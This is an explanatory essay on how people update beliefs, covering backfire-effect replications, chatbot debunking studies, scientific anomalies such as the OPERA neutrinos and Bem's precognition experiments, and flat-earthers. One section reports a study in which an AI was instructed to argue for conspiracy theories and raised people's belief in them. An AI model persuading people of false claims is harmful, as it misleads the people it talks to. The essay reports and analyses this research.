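In *When Corrections Fail*, the American political scientists Nyhan and Reifler (2010) asked 130 students at a Catholic university in the Midwest to read a mock news article about President George W. Bush defending the Iraq war during his 2004 election campaign. The article quoted Bush's warning that Saddam Hussein might have passed weapons to terrorists. Some students' version also described an official report that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction when American forces invaded. All the students then rated how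 far they agreed that Iraq had had such weapons and that Saddam had hidden or destroyed them just before the troops arrived.

Among conservatives, 32% of those who hadn't read the correction agreed with the claim it corrected, compared with 64% of those who had. For everyone else, the correction lowered agreement from 22% to 13%. Nyhan and Reifler called the conservatives' reaction a backfire effect, meaning that a correction made people believe the corrected claim more strongly. They suggested that people who read something unwelcome mentally argue against it, and can finish with more reasons for their own view than before.

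They also considered whether conservatives simply distrusted the press. They argued that someone who distrusts a source should ignore it, not move in the opposite direction. This is usually right, but the customer who became less confident in a bank because it announced that it was sound is an exception. For distrust to explain the backfire, conservatives would have to think that journalists are more likely to report that no weapons were found if the weapons exist than if they don't, which would be a strange belief even for readers who think the press is hostile.

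The bigger problem is that there were only 33 conservatives. If half of them read the correction, each student in that group accounted for about six percentage points, and the margin of error on the 32-point rise was about 32 points either way. Nyhan and Reifler's main analysis used all the students, across the full range of views from very liberal to very conservative, and found a statistically significant backfire, but a result like this needed repeating.

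They tried again a few months later with 197 students, a shorter article and a simpler question. This time the correction made conservatives less likely to believe in the weapons. Nyhan and Reifler weren't sure why. Republicans across the country had begun to give up the belief, the war may have mattered less to conservatives by then, and the new wording may have made a difference. They also attributed the article to the *New York Times* for some readers and to Fox News for others, and detected no effect of the source.

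### Looking for it again

The result became famous in a stronger form than they had published. In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Nyhan (2021) counts two backfires in their five experiments and complains that people took these to show that all corrections do harm.

Two other political scientists, Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter, searched for the effect on a much larger scale. The journalism site Poynter (2016) described an early draft in which they showed 8,100 people corrections of politicians' claims on 36 topics. Only the correction about Iraq's weapons backfired, and a simpler wording got rid of the effect. Even if corrections had no influence, a conventional statistical test would flag about one topic in 36 as a backfire by chance.

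Wood and Porter eventually ran five experiments with 10,100 people and 52 claims. They chose divisive issues, where a backfire seemed most likely, but found none on any of the 52, according to *Is the “backfire effect” real?* (2026) on the blog The Logic of Science. Corrections moved liberals towards the facts on 85% of the issues, moderates on 96% and conservatives on 83%, according to Mind Hacks' *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018). The Logic of Science also lists more than a dozen studies that failed to find a consistent backfire, including work by some of the researchers who first reported the effect.

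Nyhan had published a striking result on backfire effects. After other people tested it more rigorously than he had, he changed his mind, and he now thinks such effects are "extremely rare in practice".

This mostly counts against the idea that ordinary political beliefs are trapped priors, which get stronger whatever the evidence. But these experiments compare the average belief of people who read a correction with the average of people who didn't. If a correction moved 60 people in a hundred towards the facts and 10 away from them, the average would still improve. So the failed replications rule out a backfire in most people, or in conservatives as a group, but not in a few individuals.

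### What a correction usually does

Researchers now usually say that people move in the direction of the evidence, but often only slightly and not for long. Nyhan cites meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, suggesting that corrections are moderately effective, but less so when the subject is real politics. Even these estimates may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect.

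The improvement often fades. In April 2011, Barack Obama answered the rumour that he was born abroad about as clearly as one can imagine, by releasing the full version of his birth certificate. More Americans then believed that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 the proportion had fallen back to its earlier level.

People who returned to the rumour only because they forgot the certificate made a mistake, since it was still good evidence. But a survey can't distinguish them from people who heard the rumour again from a politician they trusted. Nyhan thinks both happen, and that the steady supply of such messages explains much of the return.

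Corrections also rarely reach the people who need them. Among Americans who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website before the 2016 election, only 3% also read the fact-check. A belief that is easy to weaken in an experiment can therefore last for years outside it. In 2015, a decade after the first backfire experiment, 42% of Americans still thought that American troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq.

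Evidence also changes factual beliefs more easily than attitudes. In an experiment by Nyhan, Reifler, Wood and Porter, reading a correction of something Donald Trump had said about crime made people's beliefs about crime more accurate, whichever candidate they supported. In other studies, people accepted a fact but blamed someone else for it or doubted the source afterwards, and sometimes their opinion of the policy or politician didn't change at all.

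People who accept a correction but keep their opinion are probably evading the evidence in some cases. However, an opinion usually rests on several facts. If someone has four equally good reasons for supporting a war and loses one, their support should fall only a little. Other people form the opinion first and pick up the false claim because it suits them, which Nyhan says often happens. Their opinion didn't depend on the claim, so giving up the claim doesn't undermine it. To find out what it did depend on, we would need to ask them, and few experiments do.

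### Arguing with a chatbot

Most corrections are a paragraph or two of general facts. A committed believer may know much more about the subject than the person who wrote the correction, and may believe for reasons it doesn't mention. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that this was why earlier attempts to talk people out of conspiracy theories had mostly failed. They used a chatbot running GPT-4 Turbo because it could answer each person's own arguments.

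The procedure went like this:

1. You describe a conspiracy theory that you believe and explain what convinced you.
2. The AI summarises the theory in a sentence, and you rate your belief in it from 0 ("definitely false") to 100 ("definitely true"). The researchers kept only people who believed their theory.
3. You exchange three rounds of messages with the AI, which takes about eight minutes. It knows your reasons and your rating, and has instructions to persuade you that the theory is wrong.
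4. You rate your belief again.

A randomly chosen control group talked to the same AI about something unrelated. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

In the first study, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group. About 27% of the people who argued with the AI ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. In the second study, the difference was 12.3 points. The researchers recontacted participants from the first study after ten days and after two months, and found no sign that the effect had faded. The difference was still 12.7 points when they assumed that everyone who dropped out had returned to their original belief.

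People who trusted institutions and AI more also changed their minds more, as we would expect if they were taking the source's reliability into account. Among people who said the theory was extremely important to how they saw the world, the effect was about 6 points, though it could be close to zero or as large as 11.

The published data contained mistakes. According to a notice by Meagan Phelan for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which publishes *Science*, the researchers had applied their rules for excluding participants inconsistently, and a coding error had added extra rows to the public data. *Science* issued an expression of concern, and Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the researchers reanalysed the data and stood by their findings. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues posted corrected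 data. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people instead of 2,190, and belief still falls by about 20%. The exact figures above come from the original paper, so the corrected ones may differ slightly.

### Do the facts do the work?

An AI might persuade people because it is polite or because they think machines are impartial, rather than because of what it tells them about the Moon landings. Several later experiments tested these explanations.

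*Just the facts* varied the conversation in eight ways with 1,297 people, and the effect persisted through most of the changes. According to a summary by the ADL, an American anti-hate organisation, the factual content of the AI's replies accounts for most of the effect. *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert* reports an experiment with 955 people in which the arguments also worked on those who thought a human expert had written them. So the effect doesn't seem to depend on special trust in AI.

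Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, recruited 1,802 Republicans who thought there had been fraud in the 2020 presidential election. One version of the AI tailored its information to each person's claims, and another tailored its arguments to their values. Both lowered people's confidence in their claims more than an unrelated conversation or a bare statement that the claim was wrong. The appeal to values did no better or worse than the information. The strongest election deniers changed the most, although people who start at the top of a scale also have the most room to move down.

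Rand's *AI dialogues reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and antisemitism* reports an experiment with 1,224 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory about Jews. These theories often go with prejudice, so belief in them seemed hard to change with factual argument. Talking to an AI reduced that belief, and people who had started out unfavourable towards Jews became more favourable.

The effect is much smaller when there are fewer settled facts to offer. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports experiments on the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, run while rumours were still circulating. In the Kirk experiment, arguing with the AI raised trust in the official explanation by about 5 points out of 100 compared with an irrelevant chat. A plain list of information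 did nearly as well, and the difference was not statistically significant. The 5 points measure trust in an official account rather than belief in a favourite theory, so we can't compare them directly with the earlier 12 or 17. But if a list works about as well as a conversation, most of the persuasion must come from the information.

### The same chatbot on the other side

People who follow the facts should be harder to persuade of something false. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) tested this by telling an AI to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory. On average, the AI raised belief when arguing for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it. Both effects also spread to conspiracy theories the conversation hadn't mentioned.

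The averages don't show that large changes were more common when the AI argued against the theory. In that case, 16% of people changed their rating by 40 points or more, compared with 7% when it argued for the theory. Many people came to think that a false theory might be partly true, while a smaller number largely stopped believing one.

These figures let us estimate how much evidence a chatbot's persuasiveness provides. Suppose you are 50% confident in a claim, and a chatbot argues for it. You can't tell whether it is arguing for the true side, but your confidence rises to 90%. In this experiment, a change of at least 40 points was about 2.3 times as common when the AI argued for the true side as when it argued for the false one. So the shift alone should raise your confidence only to about 70%. To justify 90%, you would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9, and you would have to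 get the rest by checking what the chatbot told you.

This is Scott Alexander's argument for learned helplessness, with a measured likelihood ratio instead of a guess. The ratio is small, but it isn't 1, so feeling convinced is some evidence that a claim is true. The ratio is only a rough guide, since it comes from one experiment with particular theories and one kind of AI.

The researchers also told the AI to use only accurate information while it promoted the conspiracy theory, and this made it much less persuasive. So truth has an advantage when the persuader can't invent things. People who get their information from videos aren't protected from invented claims, so we needn't assume that the flat-earthers Landrum interviewed were unusual.

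### Beliefs that hardly moved

Some experiments have found much more resistance. For *Neural correlates of maintaining one’s political beliefs in the face of counterevidence*, Kaplan, Gimbel and Harris (2016) scanned the brains of 40 American liberals while they read arguments against their strongly held political and non-political views. A Polish team led by the psychologist Małgorzata Kossowska has now repeated the study. Dolan (2026) describes how the new study worked in *Challenges to political beliefs might engage brain networks tied to self-reflection*.

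The participants were 43 strongly left-wing Poles, mostly young women. Each read 16 statements they had already agreed with. Half were political, such as "Abortion should be legal", and half were not, such as "Thomas Edison invented the light bulb". After each statement they read five counterarguments, for ten seconds each, and then rated the statement again. They became less confident of the non-political statements but hardly changed their political views.

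While participants read the challenges to their political views, the scanner showed more activity in the default mode network, a set of brain regions that becomes active when people think about themselves. Kossowska and Knorr (2026), in *Facts Won't Save Us*, add that people with more activity in one of these regions, the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, changed their political views less, as Kaplan and colleagues had also found. Kossowska and Knorr conclude that people experience a challenge to their politics partly as a threat to who they are.

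That may be true, but the design makes it hard to tell. "Abortion should be legal" is a judgement about how society ought to work, and the arguments against it were moral ones from Polish public debate, while the arguments against Edison having invented the light bulb were factual. An engaged left-wing Pole has heard the case against abortion many times, and an argument you have already weighed shouldn't change your view again. Most people have never heard that other inventors made light bulbs before Edison, and they should change their minds when they do. Someone with no attachment to any political identity could therefore show the same pattern.

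The brain scans don't show why people resisted changing their minds, either. People may think about themselves when they read about abortion because they are protecting their identity, or because a question about their values is partly a question about themselves. The people who resisted most may also be those who had thought about the issue most.

Kossowska's team has also run larger experiments without a scanner, on people from across the political spectrum. Some participants read strong arguments against their views, and others did an unrelated task for the same length of time. Those who did the unrelated task hardly changed their views, so the arguments caused the change in the first group. People at both political extremes changed their views less than people near the middle, and everybody changed their views less on political questions than on others. In Poland, right-wingers were slightly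 more willing to change their minds than left-wingers. Kossowska and Knorr suggest that this is because right-wingers there felt their views were secure after years of populist government.

They describe the pattern as rigidity at the extremes, but some of it would appear even if everyone followed Bayes' rule. Suppose a piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio of 3 against a belief. A person who is 50% confident in the belief should fall to 25%, while a person at 95% should fall only to 86%. If people at the extremes are surer of their views, they should move fewer points on the same evidence, and we can't tell whether they moved too few without knowing how sure they were.

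### Who takes part

The experiments in which people changed their minds most share some limits, the first being that everyone in them volunteered. In the first chatbot study, 72% of the people who completed the opening questions counted as believers in a conspiracy theory, so these were ordinary Americans with some doubts about an official story, and few can have built their lives around it. The closest we have to an estimate for committed believers is the 6-point effect among people whose theory was extremely important to them, and even they had agreed to discuss it with an AI for a few minutes.

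Costello and colleagues also put their chatbot on a public website. In *Debunkbot Analysis*, Dollman (2025) found that 61% of the users who shared their results became less certain of their theory, 23% didn't change and 17% became more certain. The most common single result was to start and finish at 100%. By Cromwell's rule, anyone who literally meant 100% couldn't have become less certain. Dollman thinks these people were trolling or didn't understand the scale.

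The 17% isn't clear evidence of the backfire effect in individuals. There was no control group, and people who rate the same thing twice often give different numbers, so we can't tell how many of the 17% were reacting to the argument. The site also invited visitors to test their beliefs against an AI, which might have encouraged some of them to see keeping their belief as winning.

Flat Earth came up 1,046 times on the website, but this is limited evidence of whether flat-earthers respond to argument. The users were mostly well-educated Democrats who had probably read about the study in the news, and some claimed to believe the satirical theory that birds aren't real. About a third of visitors refused to let researchers use their data, and Dollman points out that people suspicious enough to refuse are the ones researchers would most like to study.

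### What people report, and for how long

The second limit is that almost all of these results are ratings that people gave on a scale. After an eight-minute conversation with a chatbot that disagrees with them, people can guess what the researchers hope to see and may adjust their ratings to match. The control group doesn't rule this out, because nobody tried to change their minds about their theory. The ratings two months later are better evidence, because people had less reason to please the researchers by then. The 2026 experiment in which the AI argued for conspiracy theories is also better evidence, but only up to a point, because people could have been trying to please the researchers there too.

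People may also report a stronger belief than they hold, to show support for their side. Nyhan thinks this plays only a small role. When researchers pay people for correct answers about well-known disputes, false answers become only slightly less common, so most people who give them seem to believe them.

Two months is a long follow-up for this kind of research, but people often hold beliefs for much longer. People who accepted Obama's birth certificate as genuine in spring 2011 had a year to hear the rumour again. Someone who has argued with a chatbot once will go back to the same friends and videos, and nobody has shown what they believe several years later.

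### Moving the right way is not moving far enough

If we treat the ratings as credences, a typical believer in the chatbot studies started at roughly 80% and fell by about a fifth, to 64%. That lowers the odds from 4:1 to about 1.8:1, so believers responded as if everything the AI told them had a combined likelihood ratio of only 2.25 against the belief.

That would be far too little if the AI had given them a good answer to every reason they had listed. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20 against their belief should have lowered their confidence from 80% to 17%. In that case, they underrated strong evidence, as people did in the card experiments.

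But it could also be about right. The believers had no easy way to check the AI's claims during the conversation, and a chatbot with the opposite instructions could have been persuasive too. If being impressed by a chatbot has a likelihood ratio of about 2, they responded almost exactly as they should have. The average also combines people who gave up the theory with people who barely moved, and we don't know which of them had better reasons.

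The same difficulty affects the common finding that both political sides move in parallel, which people often take as a sign that neither is biased. Suppose one group starts at 20% and the other at 80%, and a news report raises both by 10 points. By Bayes' rule, the first group treated the report as about 1.7 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, and the second group treated it as 2.25 times as likely. The side that already agreed with the report gave it more weight, even though both moved 10 points. If the first group had also used a likelihood ratio of 2.25, it would have risen by 16 points.

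To know whether people change their beliefs enough, we need to know how strong the evidence is. Tappin and colleagues knew this for their simple signals about political statements, but nobody has found a way to measure the strength of the evidence in an eight-minute argument about who killed President Kennedy.

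## Scientists faced with results they did not believe

Some scientific disputes are easier to judge than an argument with a chatbot, because later work showed whether the surprising result was true. Scientists rightly doubted a 2011 report that neutrinos travel faster than light, and another that people can sense the future. They also doubted, wrongly, that stones fall from the sky and that the atoms in a solid can form an orderly pattern that never repeats.

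### Neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

Neutrinos are particles that can pass through the Earth almost unhindered. CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, sent a beam of them through 730 km of rock to OPERA, a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) reported that they arrived 60.7 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner than light would have, a lead of about 18 metres. The uncertainty was about 10 nanoseconds, so the result was six standard deviations from zero. Random error alone would produce a lead that large about once in a billion attempts.

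Physicists had strong reasons to doubt OPERA's result besides their trust in Einstein's theory of relativity. In 1987 they had detected neutrinos from an exploding star, which arrived within hours of its light after travelling for about 168,000 years. At the speed OPERA reported, they would have arrived about four years early. But those neutrinos had much less energy than the ones from CERN, so neutrino speed might still have depended on energy. Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow made that less likely in *New Constraints on Neutrino Velocities* (2011). They calculated that neutrinos travelling as fast as OPERA reported would give off pairs of particles and lose about three-quarters of their energy each time, so the beam should have been much weaker when it reached Italy. The team running ICARUS, another detector at Gran Sasso, looked for such pairs and found none.

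The obvious possible error was a fault in the timing. The OPERA researchers had measured the distance to within 20 cm, and Swiss and German measurement institutes had checked the link between the clocks. Adam and colleagues added up the timing errors they knew of and got about 7 nanoseconds, but this total could not include errors they hadn't thought of. They declined to interpret their result and called for a search for unknown errors. In its press release that day, CERN (2011) said that Einstein's theory was unlikely to need changing.

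Suppose a physicist was sure, at odds of a million to one, that neutrinos can't travel faster than light, and thought there was a 1 in 100 chance that such a complicated measurement contained an undiscovered fault of this kind. A single report could then reduce those odds by at most a factor of 100, so they should have fallen no lower than 10,000 to one.

In November 2011 the OPERA researchers repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses, so they could match each neutrino to the pulse that produced it. The 20 neutrinos they recorded still arrived early. The repeat ruled out only one kind of error, though it looked like confirmation. If that kind had made up a fifth of the physicist's 1 in 100 chance of error, the odds against faster-than-light neutrinos would have fallen from 10,000 to one to 8,000 to one.

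The fault was in a part that both runs had used. A GPS signal travelled to OPERA's underground clock through 8.3 km of optical fibre. The researchers had measured the fibre's delay in 2006 and confirmed it with a portable clock in 2007. When they measured it again in December 2011, it was 73 nanoseconds longer. By February they had traced the difference to a badly connected cable, which had put OPERA's clock behind and so made the neutrinos look early. They also found that the clock ran at slightly the wrong rate, which had partly hidden the effect of the cable. After correcting for both, they found that the neutrinos were 6.5 nanoseconds early, with an uncertainty of about 11.

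So the researchers had checked the right part, but they did so before it went wrong. *Time-Shift in the OPERA set-up* (2012) compared OPERA with a neighbouring detector, LVD, using 306 cosmic-ray particles that had passed through both. OPERA's clock had been out of step from August 2008 to December 2011, by about enough to explain the neutrinos' apparent early arrival. All the neutrino data came from that period, and collecting more data of the same kind would never have exposed the fault.

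*Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (Antonello, Aprili and colleagues, March 2012) reported that seven neutrinos from the same beam arrived an average of 0.3 nanoseconds early, give or take about 10. These seven were stronger evidence than OPERA's 16,000 because they didn't depend on OPERA's cable. ICARUS shared the GPS link with OPERA and relied on much the same survey of the distance, so the two experiments weren't fully independent. But a mistake in the link or the survey would have made the ICARUS neutrinos look early too, which suggested that the fault lay in something only OPERA used.

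In June 2012, less than nine months after OPERA first announced neutrinos that appeared to travel faster than light, CERN reported that OPERA and three other detectors at Gran Sasso had all measured neutrino speeds consistent with the speed of light.

### Experiments on sensing the future

In 2011, the American psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments that seemed to show precognition, the ability to sense future events. In the first, people guessed which of two curtains on a screen hid a picture, but the computer chose the curtain only after they had guessed. When the picture was erotic, they were right 53.1% of the time. Luck alone would produce a score at least that high in about one experiment in 100. With other pictures, they did no better than chance.

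The psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and his colleagues reanalysed the experiments that year with a Bayesian test. Even the hypothesis that best fits the first experiment, that people have exactly a 53.1% chance of guessing right, makes its result only about 20 times as likely as luck does. Less exact hypotheses do worse because they give more probability to scores that didn't occur. In the reanalysis, one of ten tests substantially supported precognition, three substantially supported its absence and six gave little support to either. Bem and two colleagues replied that the reanalysis had assumed implausibly large effects and so was unfair to small ones.

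This dispute mattered less than the chance of error. Eight of Bem's nine experiments gave statistically significant results, which luck alone would almost never produce. But in the same year the psychologists Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn showed that a few ordinary choices, such as when to stop collecting data and which measure to report, can raise the false-positive rate from 5% to about 60%. If Bem's methods gave each experiment a 50% chance of succeeding without precognition, he would get at least eight successes out of nine about 2% of the time, so the whole set could raise the odds of precognition by a factor of at most about 50.

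*Failing the Future* (Ritchie, Wiseman and French, 2012) reports three attempts to repeat Bem's experiment, in which people seemed to remember words better if they practised them after the memory test. The researchers registered their plans in advance, tested 150 people in all and found no effect. *Feeling the future* (Bem, Tressoldi and colleagues, 2016) then pooled 90 experiments from 33 laboratories in 14 countries and found an overall effect of more than six standard deviations. That is about as strong as OPERA's result, and it had a similar weakness. If many of the laboratories made the same flexible choices, or left their failures unpublished, pooling their results would reduce the role of chance without removing the shared error.

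The Transparent Psi Project tried to remove these errors before collecting any data. As Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, explain, the organisers got 15 researchers who accepted Bem's interpretation and 14 who rejected it to agree on the method. They repeated his first experiment in several laboratories and took these precautions:

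- They published their hypotheses and analysis in advance, which stopped anyone from choosing a favourable measure later.
- The computer sent every guess straight to a public website that kept a record of any changes, so nobody could quietly drop bad sessions.
- Laboratories filmed trial sessions to show that they followed the procedure, and outside auditors checked the research.

People guessed right 49.89% of the time.

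Because the believers had approved the method, they couldn't easily blame it afterwards. Patrizio Tressoldi, who had worked with Bem on the pooled analysis, was one of the project's authors, and Bem had helped design the procedure. If people had guessed right 53% of the time, the sceptics would also have found it hard to suggest the kind of tampering found in Soal's records.

Preventing errors doesn't rule out chance results. In *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol* (2025), Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues used the same procedures in three further studies with 26,483 people. The first found no precognition, but a closer look at the data suggested that people were doing slightly worse than chance. The second tested this and seemed to confirm it, with 49.65% correct and a probability of 0.013 of getting such a result by luck. In the third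 and largest study, 50.07% were correct. The researchers couldn't identify the cause of the second result but think a false positive is more plausible than a psychic effect.

According to a remark quoted in *Why Most Research Findings About Psi Are False*, Bem's experiments persuaded very few scientists that psi exists, but they made scientists distrust the way psychologists do experiments, because Bem had used common methods. This response was consistent, since anyone who decides that common methods can produce eight successes when there is no real effect has to trust those methods less when they support something believable.

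### Stones from the sky

In *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, Jaynes gives the example of meteorites. When the French mathematician Laplace was young, people who knew mechanics dismissed falling stones as folklore. They also discounted the reports because most came from peasants, according to Linda Hall Library's *Jean-Baptiste Biot*. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Didn't Believe in Meteorites Until 1803* notes that people had also reported rains of blood. If people tell such stories whether or not anything has fallen, one more story is weak evidence.

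People who had seen the stones could still doubt where they came from. The stones might be ordinary rocks that lightning had struck, debris from a volcano, or lumps that had formed in the air like hail. In 1794 the German physicist Ernst Chladni argued that they came from space. That June, stones fell near Siena in front of many witnesses, including English visitors. Ursula Marvin, a historian of the subject, argues that disbelief began to give way then (Meteorite Times' *Siena, Wold Cottage, L'Aigle, Soldani, Chladni, Baptiste-Biot, King and Howard* describes her work). But Vesuvius had erupted the day before, so people could still attribute the stones to a volcano.

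In 1802 the English chemist Edward Howard told the Royal Society that stones do fall from the sky. He had analysed stones from places as far apart as Italy, Yorkshire and India and found that they were alike and contained nickel. A shared superstition might explain why people in three countries told the same story, but not why their stones contained the same metal.

On 26 April 1803, more than 3,000 stones fell around L'Aigle in Normandy, and the French government sent the young physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot to investigate. He first looked at the local minerals and manufactured objects, then took statements from coachmen, travellers, clergymen and others (*Jean-Baptiste Biot, founder of the scientific study of meteorites*, Cambridge Blog, 2021). He searched the factories for anything resembling the stones and found nothing. Biot was testing the possible sources of error one at a time, and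 questioning people who had little in common made it less likely that a single rumour lay behind all their accounts.

The remaining doubt disappeared quickly. Amusing Planet's *The L'Aigle Meteorite Shower And The Birth of Meteoritics* (2024) quotes a contemporary who wrote that "we moved from doubt to certainty" within a few months. Laplace also changed his mind.

Scientists had reason to doubt a single report of a stone falling from the sky, since astronomers knew of no supply of stones in space and didn't discover the first asteroid until 1801. They had less reason to keep dismissing reports one by one because of who made them, since seeing a stone land takes no education. Someone who considered the reports together and compared the stones could have taken the reports seriously well before 1803.

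### Crystals that broke the rules

In an ordinary crystal, the same arrangement of atoms repeats at regular intervals, like tiles on a floor. Squares and hexagons can cover a floor this way, but regular pentagons leave gaps. So when crystallographers fire electrons through such a crystal, the resulting pattern of spots may look the same after a quarter or a sixth of a turn, but never after a fifth or a tenth.

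On 8 April 1982 the Israeli materials scientist Dan Shechtman saw a tenfold pattern from a rapidly cooled alloy of aluminium and manganese. He wrote "10fold???" in his notebook, according to Physics Today's *Nobel Prize in Chemistry honors the discovery of quasicrystals* (2011). PBS's *Quasicrystals win chemistry Nobel* adds that he told himself there could be "no such creature".

Error was a plausible explanation here too. Several ordinary crystals can grow together at different angles, which crystallographers call twinning, and their combined diffraction spots can look like a forbidden pattern. *Quasicrystal discovery bags 2011 chemistry Nobel* (Banks, 2011) reports that the *Journal of Applied Physics* rejected Shechtman's paper on the grounds that it wouldn't interest physicists. He finally published in November 1984, with three co-authors.

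After that, examples came from laboratories around the world. Shechtman says in Nordic Life Science's *Dan Shechtman* that other scientists began to remember structures they hadn't been able to classify. Each of them was probably reasonable to attribute one odd pattern to twinning. But because they discarded the patterns instead of publishing them, nobody could see how many there were. Together they made the same mistake as a person who dismisses each contrary report and forgets it before the next one arrives.

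Many crystallographers trusted X-rays more than electron microscopes, and Shechtman's grains were too small for X-ray work. In 1987 researchers grew larger ones, and X-rays showed the same forbidden symmetry. The geometrical rule against that symmetry still holds for patterns that repeat. Crystallographers had made the mistaken auxiliary assumption that only repeating patterns give sharp spots.

Linus Pauling, a founder of modern structural chemistry and winner of two Nobel prizes, rejected this until he died in 1994. He argued in *Nature* in 1985 that the patterns came from twinned cubic crystals. He joked that there were no quasicrystals, "only quasi-scientists". His explanation was reasonable to test in 1985, as Vulcan had been, but it required twins in every new alloy and became less plausible as laboratories found more and better examples. Shechtman won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in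 2011.

### What changed people's minds

| Result | Main suspected error | Evidence that settled it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrinos faster than light | Faulty timing | A cable check, and detectors with separate timing | Under 9 months |
| Precognition | Flexible analysis, unpublished failures | An experiment that both sides designed | 12 years, though most scientists never believed it |
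| Falling stones | Folklore, lightning, volcanoes | Chemical analysis and Biot's inquiry | 9 years from Siena to L'Aigle |
| Quasicrystals | Twinned crystals | Samples from many laboratories, then X-rays | 5 years from discovery to X-rays |

The statistical strength of the first report was a poor guide to whether the result was true. The two claims reported at six standard deviations were false, while Shechtman and Chladni were right, though Shechtman started with a strange diffraction pattern and Chladni with a collection of old accounts of falling stones. A better guide was whether the result survived a check that didn't share its likely source of error. The neutrinos' apparent early arrival disappeared when researchers timed them with a different clock, but Shechtman's tenfold pattern appeared with a different instrument too.

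It also helped if doubters could examine the disputed object themselves. Villagers at L'Aigle sold stones to collectors, and any laboratory with the right equipment could make Shechtman's alloy. Precognition, if it existed, would appear only as a small excess of correct guesses. Detecting a 3-percentage-point excess at six standard deviations would take about 10,000 guesses, and a doubter would still have to trust whoever collected them.

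In all four cases the first doubters had good reasons, which would have been about the same whether the result was true or false. The unreasonable doubters were those who stayed just as sure after the independent checks.

### What famous cases can't tell us

Four cases can't show how often doubters are right. These are famous because they make good stories, and forgotten results might give a different picture. Most anomalies probably turn out to be errors, such as a loose cable, that somebody fixes before announcing anything. Some true results may also have disappeared because the doubters won, as Shechtman's might have if he had given up in 1983.

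We don't know exactly how confident the doubters were. In June 2012 Sergio Bertolucci, CERN's research director, said that the final neutrino result was "what we all expected deep down", but by then everyone knew the answer. The physicist Jim Al-Khalili committed himself earlier, promising in 2011 to eat his boxer shorts on live television if the neutrinos really were faster than light. But even from that promise we can't tell whether he thought the chance was one in a thousand or one in a billion, and a Bayesian calculation would need to know which.

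There seems to be no systematic count of how often results that shock a whole field survive. The closest evidence comes from attempts to repeat ordinary social science experiments. Kekecs and colleagues describe a project that repeated 21 of them, of which 13 held up. Psychologists had estimated beforehand how likely each one was to fail. For the findings that held up, an average of 26% of the psychologists put the chance of failure at one half or more. The average for all 21 findings was 43%, which implies about 70% for the eight that failed. Doubt was therefore about 2.7 times as common for findings that failed as for those that held up, so it is useful but weak evidence that a result is wrong.

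Those 21 findings weren't chosen for being surprising. When a group called the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology experiments in 2015, it also rated how surprising the original results were, and the more surprising ones held up less often. But a surprising result in psychology is usually far less surprising than a neutrino travelling faster than light, and nobody has enough cases of that kind to work out how often they hold up.

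## Believers whose predictions failed: flat-earthers and a doomsday group

Flat-earthers and believers in flying saucers have also made definite predictions that failed, some of them on camera. The evidence that such failures strengthen belief is much weaker than many people think, but people don't always give up a belief when its predictions fail.

### The gyroscope

The documentary *Behind the Curve* (2018) follows several American flat-earthers, including Bob Knodel, a host of the YouTube channel Globebusters. Knodel and his colleagues spent about $20,000 on a ring laser gyroscope, a sensitive instrument for detecting rotation. Like most flat-earthers, they think that the Earth stands still, so they expected the gyroscope to show no drift. If the Earth is a globe that turns once a day, the gyroscope should drift 15 degrees an hour.

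The gyroscope drifted by 15 degrees an hour. Knodel says in the film that they "obviously were not willing to accept that" and started looking for ways to show that the drift wasn't caused by the Earth's motion. They suggested the gyroscope was picking up "heavenly energies" and looked for a casing to block them.

This excuse is less desperate than it sounds. Flat-earthers think the sky turns above us once a day, so an influence from the sky might well produce a drift of 15 degrees an hour. Shielding the gyroscope also made sense, just as the OPERA researchers were right to check their cable. But nobody had any other evidence for heavenly energies, and they become less plausible each time a new casing doesn't change the drift.

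The drift is evidence that the Earth turns, but a flat disc could turn too. To test the shape, they could have taken the gyroscope to different latitudes. If it measures rotation about the local vertical, its drift on a globe should be 15 degrees an hour times the sine of the latitude, which is about 10 degrees an hour in Denver, 7.5 in New Orleans and zero at the equator. On a turning disc, the drift should be 15 degrees an hour everywhere.

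A contributor to *The Final Experiment*, a thread on the debunking forum Metabunk, recalls thinking that the gyroscope would surely end the flat-earth movement. But even the people in the film carried on. One of them, Jeran Campanella, tried to show that water is flat by looking for a distant light through holes at the same height above it. The light appeared only when his assistant held it well above the holes, as expected over curved water. Campanella said "interesting" and went on promoting a flat Earth for about six years.

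### Four flat-earthers in Antarctica

On the usual flat-earth map, the North Pole is at the centre of a disc, Antarctica is a wall of ice around the rim, and the sun circles above. Do the Math's *A Theory Gone Flat* (2025) explains that this sun must be fairly close to the disc, because people in different places see it at different heights at the same moment, and that it must move around, because it is noon in Venezuela when it is midnight in Borneo. People at the rim should therefore see it approach and go away every day. On a tilted globe, by contrast, the sun stays up for weeks in the far south around the December solstice.

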